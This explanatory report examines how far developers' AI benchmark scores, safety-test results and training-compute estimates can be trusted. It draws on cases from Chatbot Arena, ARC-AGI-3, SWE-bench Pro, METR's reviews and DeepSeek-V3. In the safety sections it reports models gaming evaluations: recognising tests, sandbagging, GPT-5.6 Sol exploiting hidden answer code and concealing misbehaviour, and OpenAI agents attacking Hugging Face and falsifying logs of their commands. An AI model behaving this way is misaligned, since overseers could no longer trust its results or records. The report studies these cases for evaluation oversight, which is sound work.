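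OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's 10%, so a rater who checked only whether OpenAI had disclosed the lower number would have found nothing wrong. But a customer who remembered the headline score would have expected the product to solve more than twice as many problems as it did.

Llama 4 is the third case, and the only one in which a senior insider has called the results improper. In April 2025, Meta promoted the model using its ranking on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a site where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. *Behind the Numbers* (2025), from the blog GizmoTechGuru, reports that Meta admitted the version on the Arena differed from the one developers could download. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, formerly its chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI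 quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026).

Epoch's table also includes Llama 4 Maverick, whose gap is the largest of the seven but well within the noise. Its GPQA score held up, but that didn't show whether its Arena ranking applied to the model people could download.

### How choosing the best of many raises a score

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let a few developers test models privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the three months they studied. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena.

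Choosing the best score exaggerates a model's ability even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus an error, because only a limited number of people vote. The variant with the highest measured score is likely to be one that got lucky. If *N* equally good variants have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error σ, the highest score will on average exceed the true one by

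- 0.56σ for 2 variants
- 1.54σ for 10 variants
- 2.0σ for 27 variants.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error of each score is about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. With the same standard error, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add a little over 20 points to the score. That increase corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against an equally good opponent. It hardly matters to a user but could move a model up several places in the ranking.

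Real variants also differ in quality. When the team entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Some of that difference is probably real, and a developer that releases the better version can fairly claim it. The part due to chance disappears when someone measures the model again. If the developer releases a different version from the one tested, as Meta did, the score may not apply to the product at all.

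The formula is a better guide to the size of the effect than the simulation, which the paper describes inconsistently. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary benchmarks. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard error of 2 points, a developer that ran the test twice and published the better result would gain 1.1 points on average, the same as the mean excess in Epoch's table. Choosing the better of just two runs could therefore produce the excess, but small differences in prompts could have the same effect, so the match doesn't show that any developer did this.

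### Two correct scores for one model

ARC Prize measured two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The gap came mostly from the harness, and selection can't account for it. OpenAI published the 99.9%, so its figure matched one independent run and exceeded the other by 37 points. ARC Prize got the lower score with its Standard harness, which compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the higher one with the Provider Adapter, which tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The higher score also cost less to produce, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A customer who builds a product with those memory features might reasonably care more about the higher score.

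Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same mistake in its launch coverage. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

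OpenAI also changed its figures during the Astra launch. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five metrics had changed by the evening of September 3. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it states falsehoods) fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2% a day later. Sol's score on a hacking benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but OpenAI said it might reverse that change because the higher score used a reasoning level it doesn't sell. Some revisions helped competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points" and that it made the fixes to give its best estimates.

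The biggest swing, in the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, looks less suspicious when converted into problems solved. The model's score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. That tier has 43 problems, two of them public, and the three scores match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on the other 41. The drop of nearly 10 points was a difference of four problems. At a true rate of 83%, the standard error on 41 problems is about 6 points, so repeated runs would produce differences of this size. OpenAI's "few percentage points" is too low for a test this small.

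Selecting a higher score explains one other change better than noise does. A draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch listed 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave 99.9%. In ARC Prize's results, Astra's Provider Adapter score is 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% one or two settings lower. OpenAI may have switched from the highest setting to the best-scoring one. Its note about taking the maximum score at any effort level would cover that switch.

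### Errors in the tests

If a benchmark's answer key contains errors, a developer and an independent tester can report the same score and both be wrong about the model. In 2026, two widely used benchmarks turned out to have serious errors of this kind.

Epoch AI announced in May, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's summary of Epoch's announcements, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores had mostly been too low, whoever measured them. A forecaster who compared one model's score from before the correction with another's from after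 it would mistake part of the correction's effect for progress.

SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks, has faults that can make scores too high or too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software flagged 286 suspect tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all 731), and the engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

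Some of the broken tasks have tests that require details missing from the instructions, so correct solutions fail. Others have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. False passes must be fairly common. If 200 of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the best models, which scored 80.3%, must have passed at least 56 broken tasks.

Some models also looked up the answers. The tasks come from real software projects whose later history contains the fix. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports a test by Cursor, which makes coding tools and a competing model. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell by only 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix. The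 Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, had already removed the benchmark from its rankings for this reason.

These two benchmarks are probably not exceptional. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten AI agent benchmarks that found invalid tasks in seven. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

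### What error rate can be stated?

No one has published a general error rate for developers' benchmark scores. The closest evidence is from Epoch, which found no significant gaps in seven self-reported scores, a small sample. If 35% of all such scores had gaps large enough to fail Epoch's test, the chance of finding none in a random sample of seven would still be about 5% (0.65⁷). Epoch's sample wasn't random, because it tested each developer's best model on a popular public benchmark, where developers could expect outsiders to check.

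The large gaps can't be used to calculate a rate either, because they became known for being large, and nobody has counted the unremarkable scores around them. They all favour the developer, but journalists have little reason to write about a company that understated its model's performance. The 51.9% divergence rate in Evaluation Cards includes disagreements between outsiders. For GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, for example, Reuel and colleagues found 84.7% on the site LLM Stats and 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. Whether a developer's score of 95% looked inflated would depend on which of these it was compared with.

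Replications of academic work fail more often, but they test researchers' claims about models rather than developers' claims. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) repeated software-engineering studies that used commercial models, and could not reproduce any of the results for which the models were still available. One study had reported an 85.5% success rate at translating code, but the rerun gave 50.1% to 54.5%. Some results in another study were better on the rerun than in the original. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. The replicators found that the papers had understated how well the models did before the training. Developers could exaggerate an improvement in the same way by testing a competitor or an older model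 carelessly, so the comparison scores in a launch chart need checking as well as the new model's.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) may already contain the best data for estimating these differences. It matched developers' scores with Artificial Analysis's measurements on thirteen benchmarks to compare ways of weighting benchmarks in an overall score. Pairs like these could show how large the gaps usually are and whose scores tend to be higher, if someone also recorded the settings behind each score. Recording them may be hard for agentic tests. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), the eight papers that introduced agentic benchmarks scored 0.38 out of 1 on average for how well they documented their evaluations, and none fully specified the software environment.

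Until such a study appears, the evidence supports only a narrow claim. The seven self-reported GPQA Diamond scores in Epoch's table were about 1 point too high on average, with a plausible range from 1 point too low to 3 points too high. We have no comparable estimate for scores that depend on a special harness, heavy computation or an unreleased version, only individual cases such as the gaps of about 15 points for o3 and 37 for Astra. Independent checks of frontier models arrive weeks to months after release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), so the scores are most uncertain when readers are most interested in them.

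## How reliable are developers' safety test results?

Nobody can estimate an error rate for developers' safety results because outsiders have repeated very few of the tests. In the best-known repeats, the developer's original figure greatly understated the model's capabilities. Reviewers who read developers' risk reports in 2026 mostly agreed that the risks were low, but they found some of the evidence too weak to support that conclusion.

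### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

If a model breaks into a test computer without having seen the answer, it can break into computers of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a confusing prompt. So a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, unlike a high one, is reliable only if the tester got the model to perform at its best. People who want to misuse the model can also keep improving their tools and prompts long after the developer has finished testing.

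*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 AI Lab Watch post by Zach Stein-Perlman, collected three cases in which two measurements of the same ability were far apart. The models are now old, but the cases still show how large such differences can be.

| Developer | Test | Developer's figure | Other figure | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used its own setup |
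| Meta | One set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind | Its only test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several attempts |

Both RE-Bench scores are for Claude Sonnet 3.6, a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so changing the tester affected the score ten times as much as changing the model. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but, according to AI Lab Watch, didn't explain why.

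Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the same model, while Epoch measured 55%. Anthropic's figure was higher than the outsider's on a test of ordinary ability and lower on a test of a potentially dangerous one. Both differences are in the direction one would expect from Anthropic's incentives, but two results for one model are too few to establish a pattern, and differences in settings could explain both.

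In DeepMind's case, both figures may be correct because they measure different things. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The higher number is more relevant when the user can easily tell which attempt worked, as a hacker usually can. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it in any of ten tries, reasoning that a 10% success rate can probably be raised a lot with little work. It later gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks, as OpenAI did.

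Meta's figure was badly wrong, since the model could pass every test in the set. Stein-Perlman believes Meta's conclusion was still right and the model had no dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's tests hadn't shown this.

Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples because companies publish too little about their elicitation for anyone to study it systematically. The examples show that a low result can be wrong by a factor of several, but they don't show how often this happens.

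Outside testers have had more help since then. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, access to its unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such work gives outsiders a better chance of finding out when a developer's own score is too low, though it doesn't make a low score trustworthy.

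### From a score to a conclusion

Even an accurate score doesn't show that a model is safe unless the developer has said what score would count as dangerous. A developer that sets this threshold after seeing the results can always put it just above the model's score. In the spring 2025 reports that Stein-Perlman reviewed, developers often gave no threshold or didn't explain the ones they had.

OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. On three, o3 matched or beat human experts, and OpenAI said the fourth was close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for the test to be useful in comparing them. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That may have been correct, but OpenAI didn't explain how it reached that conclusion from the scores, or what result would have changed it.

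Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge relevant to weapons, but didn't say how well people do on them. A score of 60% would be reassuring if experts scored 95% and alarming if they scored 40%. The model's hacking results were easier to accept because the scores were low enough to suggest safety even without a stated threshold.

For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, was saturated and that it no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that they scored below the LAB-Bench threshold, but didn't mention its earlier conclusion about the test. The same report gives no number for Claude Opus 4 on three simulated networks that the model had to attack. It says only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of the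 three.

A rater who checked only the numbers in these reports might find no errors. The weakness is in the reasoning that connects a number to a claim about safety, so readers shouldn't treat a rating of the number as a rating of the claim.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for what reports on chemical and biological tests should contain. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with sample answers that show what an exemplary report would look like. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess existing reports. These reports often lack the information a third party would need to vouch for a test's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025 and recommended that developers disclose more where their reporting was still limited.

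Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, STREAM measures how much developers disclose. Neither would reveal an invented score, although each extra detail a developer has to give makes inventing one harder.

### Models that recognise the test

Behavioral tests assume that a model will behave the same way in real use. That assumption may fail if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

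Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in a situation it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.05 × (1 − 0.8), or 1%. Running the test ten thousand more times would make that estimate more precise, but the rate in real use would still be 5%.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's behaviour tests were, because evaluation awareness (the model recognising that it is being tested) might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and it suspected there was more. It was more confident in its conclusion because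 the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Developers publish their test results on the day of a release, before that kind of evidence exists.

A researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, argues in an article that behaviour tests are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest. Tests of what a model can do covertly seem especially weak, because models probably recognise them, testers may not have drawn out the models' full ability, and a model could deliberately do badly (sandbagging). According to the article, METR broadly accepts that current assessments are reliable, though with more uncertainty than the developers express.

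Evaluation awareness also makes better test results hard to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tests and learned from OpenAI that the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught the behaviour and disclosed it to METR. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

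The same doubt applies to the fall from 48% for Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's test of attacks on unauthorised targets. The most likely explanation may be that OpenAI fixed a problem it knew about, but Astra could also have scored 0% because it had learned to recognise the test. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

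### Three answers for one model

Cheating can also make it impossible to settle on a figure. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

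Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, for example, Sol found hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
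|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so it was not a neutral compromise. With the attempts discarded, the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

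Each way of scoring cheating is defensible. Counting it as failure measures how well Sol does the work it was given, which is what a customer wants to know. But a model that cheats on a long task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate Sol's ability. Counting cheating as success overstates ability, since copying the answer to a ten-hour task may take very little skill. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have got different figures.

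METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so without a robust measurement of its own, the independent evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's figures.

### What reviewers found in developers' risk reports

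In its risk reports, Anthropic uses test results and other evidence to draw a conclusion about the overall level of risk. METR has reviewed several of these reports since 2025. These reviews are the closest thing to a check on how developers use their own safety figures.

#### A survey of 16 people

The most specific error METR found was in Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo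 (<50% chance)".

Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to ask what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and according to METR (2026), Anthropic counted that missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and published a second version of its review without the objection.

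The survey's design matters more than the correction. If all 15 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, the result would have been the same, and nobody would call a 40% chance very low. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any changes were likely to be in the reassuring direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these people, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" and surveying more people.

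METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for reasons other than the survey. It relied heavily on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

#### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, it said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

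Anthropic's statement, "less than a factor of 2", was literally true, since the estimate was 1.97. But estimates like this have a wide margin of error. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the 1.97 was about as uncertain, the true value was almost as likely to be above 2 as below it. Readers who saw only Anthropic's statement could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2.

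METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, basing this partly on what it expects from its next models.

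The philosopher Toby Ord disputes METR's estimate. He argues that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only one readers could see.

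Readers can't settle this disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate what kinds of evidence were missing. But the public has to take METR's figure on trust, as it does Anthropic's, although METR has less reason to skew the result.

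#### Reviews with less access

How much a review can find depends on what the reviewer sees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is based only on the report itself. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but it would be unlikely to uncover a miscounted survey answer. METR learned about the missing response in February's survey only through its correspondence with Anthropic.

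METR's August investigation at OpenAI had far more data but also had limits. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice as they raised questions about the data and noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The researchers didn't check OpenAI's report on the incident, which they hadn't seen before it came out.

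Raw logs are usually the best evidence for checking a safety figure, but the systems under test can alter them. In about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of what they did, by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsification the researchers saw was on a small scale. They also had too much material for people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

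METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and it acknowledges that it knew during the investigation that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. A rater should therefore treat an outside review as better evidence than a developer's own account, but should not assume that the reviewer is disinterested.

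### What developers disclose late

An accurate system card can still mislead readers if it doesn't mention an important event. Some of the hacking incidents of 2026 became public only weeks or months later, and no published test result changed in the meantime. In at least one case, the victim announced the attack before the developer did.

A developer's safety claim can be sincere but wrong for months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal security blog, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Anyone who relied on the earlier assessment was relying on a safeguard that was partly missing.

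Routine delays have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to July 15, about a month before it came out. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

Developers can also leave out whole models, which can make the trend misleading even when the scores they report are accurate. METR's analysis of Anthropic included three internal models that were more capable than anything the company had released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace of progress had otherwise stayed the same. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

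### Figures that outsiders can't reproduce

Some of the most widely quoted safety figures come from a company's daily work, so outsiders have no test to rerun. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that the figure comes from a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. "Leads" is AL4, which means Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

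Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI work. If the rater wrongly put 10% of lower-level work in the "leads" category and made no other mistakes, the true share would be (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 18%, instead of 26%.

The February figure is some evidence against an error that large. If the same rater had put 10% of lower-level work in the wrong category in February, the share would have been at least 10%, but it was below 1%. This isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may have changed the rater, and borderline cases were probably rarer when Claude was doing less. The increase is therefore more credible than the exact 26%. The 26% also depends on which work Anthropic counts and how it divides that work into tasks, and outsiders can't check either without internal records.

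Employees' estimates of their own productivity are even weaker evidence. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. In its earlier review of the 16-person survey, METR doubted that people could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, based on its previous experiments with software developers. The productivity figure is also easy to confuse with METR's separate estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, which describes the models rather than people's work.

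Anthropic's monitoring figures are also hard to interpret. Business Today reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August, and that its monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything they shouldn't, or that the monitor misses most of what they try. For outsiders to tell which, Anthropic would have to plant known harmful decisions among the ordinary ones and publish the share that the monitor catches.

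## How is training compute estimated, and how wrong can a figure be?

Outsiders can estimate the compute used in a training run from either the hardware or the model's design. If a developer publishes the inputs, the two estimates usually agree to within a factor of about two. The developers of the largest models seldom publish enough for either method, so outsiders have to guess the inputs.

### The two formulas

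The hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

The architecture formula counts the operations that the model's design requires, whatever hardware did them:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

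| Symbol | Quantity | Do outsiders usually know it? |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of chips | Sometimes, often combined with *L* as GPU-hours |
| *L* | Training time in seconds | Sometimes |
| *H* | Peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second | Yes, if the developer names the chip and the number format |
| *U* | Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieved | Seldom |
| *P* | Active parameters | Yes for open-weight models, seldom for others |
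| *D* | Training tokens, counting repeats | Often for open-weight models, seldom for others |

Utilisation is the input usually missing from the hardware formula. Chips never reach their peak speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. Epoch AI's usual range is 30–50%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 20–60% for language models. When Epoch AI estimated what the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had spent on training, it assumed 15–35%. An outsider who knows everything except the utilisation could therefore defend any value from 15% to 60%, a fourfold range.

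Epoch prefers the architecture formula when it has enough information, because the formula doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula for regulators because it covers any training technique and requires developers to reveal less about how they build their models. The two recommendations are largely compatible, since a regulator, unlike a database editor, can demand records of chip use.

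Both formulas are approximations. The architecture formula leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate the words in a long text to each other. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. The two formulas differ from each other even more. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models from Epoch's database and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold difference isn't unusual. The developers of these models had disclosed the necessary details, so 1.4 is close to a best case.

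### DeepSeek-V3 calculated both ways

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to use both formulas. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

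Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 18 times too high, and it would put V3 far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of well below it.

The main training stage took 2.664 million hours on H800s, a type of NVIDIA processor. Epoch AI gives the H800's peak speed as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. If the chips had run at that speed the whole time, they would have done

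2.664 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The two results match if utilisation was 3.3 / 9.5, or about 35%, which is an ordinary value for a large run.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 35% is the value that makes the two formulas agree, and nobody measured it for this calculation. Any value from 20% to 60% would have seemed plausible, so DeepSeek could have reported anything from 1.5 million to 4.6 million hours without raising suspicion.

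DeepSeek's figures for GPU-hours and tokens may not be independent. It says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. DeepSeek probably calculated the total this way rather than adding up the hours from its logs. In that case, a false token count would change both compute estimates by the same percentage, and the implied utilisation would still be 35%. The parameter count is easy to check, since anyone can download the model. The comparison mainly tests whether DeepSeek's chips could have processed text at the reported speed. They could have, but that doesn't confirm how much text they processed or that there were no other runs.

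#### Why the number format matters

DeepSeek did much of V3's training in FP8, an 8-bit format in which chips can typically do twice as many operations per second as in a 16-bit one. The training reached only about 17% of the chips' FP8 peak, which is below the usual ranges for utilisation. DeepSeek's figures could still be right. It used FP8 for only some operations, so neither the FP8 peak nor the 16-bit peak is quite the right comparison, and faster arithmetic doesn't help when a chip is waiting for data.

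The choice of peak matters more if an outsider has only the hours. Assuming 40% utilisation, they would estimate 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the BF16 peak and 7.6 × 10²⁴ with the FP8 peak. The FP8 estimate is 2.3 times the result from the architecture formula.

#### Why people disputed the $5.6 million

DeepSeek also estimated the cost of training. It added 119,000 hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for later training stages, bringing the total to 2.788 million hours, and multiplied that by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The result was $5.576 million, which many people took for the cost of creating V3.

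SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, called DeepSeek's headline cost figure of $5.576 million wrong. The firm compared it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product, and said it was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. But DeepSeek's report had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* adds that the story about compute numbers was important to DeepSeek's reporting. Efficient training was a large part of what the company had to advertise.

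None of this makes the compute figure less plausible, since the dispute was about what the dollar figure covered. SemiAnalysis's $500 million isn't directly comparable with that dollar figure, because the same hardware also served other models and experiments. A rater should treat the hours and the dollars as separate figures, because the dollar figure also depends on an assumed price. At $3 per hour, it would have been $8.4 million.

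### What counts as training compute

Two honest people can use the right formula with the right inputs and still get different totals, because they count different work. The most detailed official definition of what to count is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). To check whether a model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) should generally count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

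| Computation | Does the Commission count it? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, at any stage of training | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training examples made by an AI model), including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merged into the new one or used as its starting point | Yes |
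| Training a larger "parent" model from which the new one learned | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores the new model's answers during training | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Exploratory research that only taught the developer's staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

#### Synthetic data

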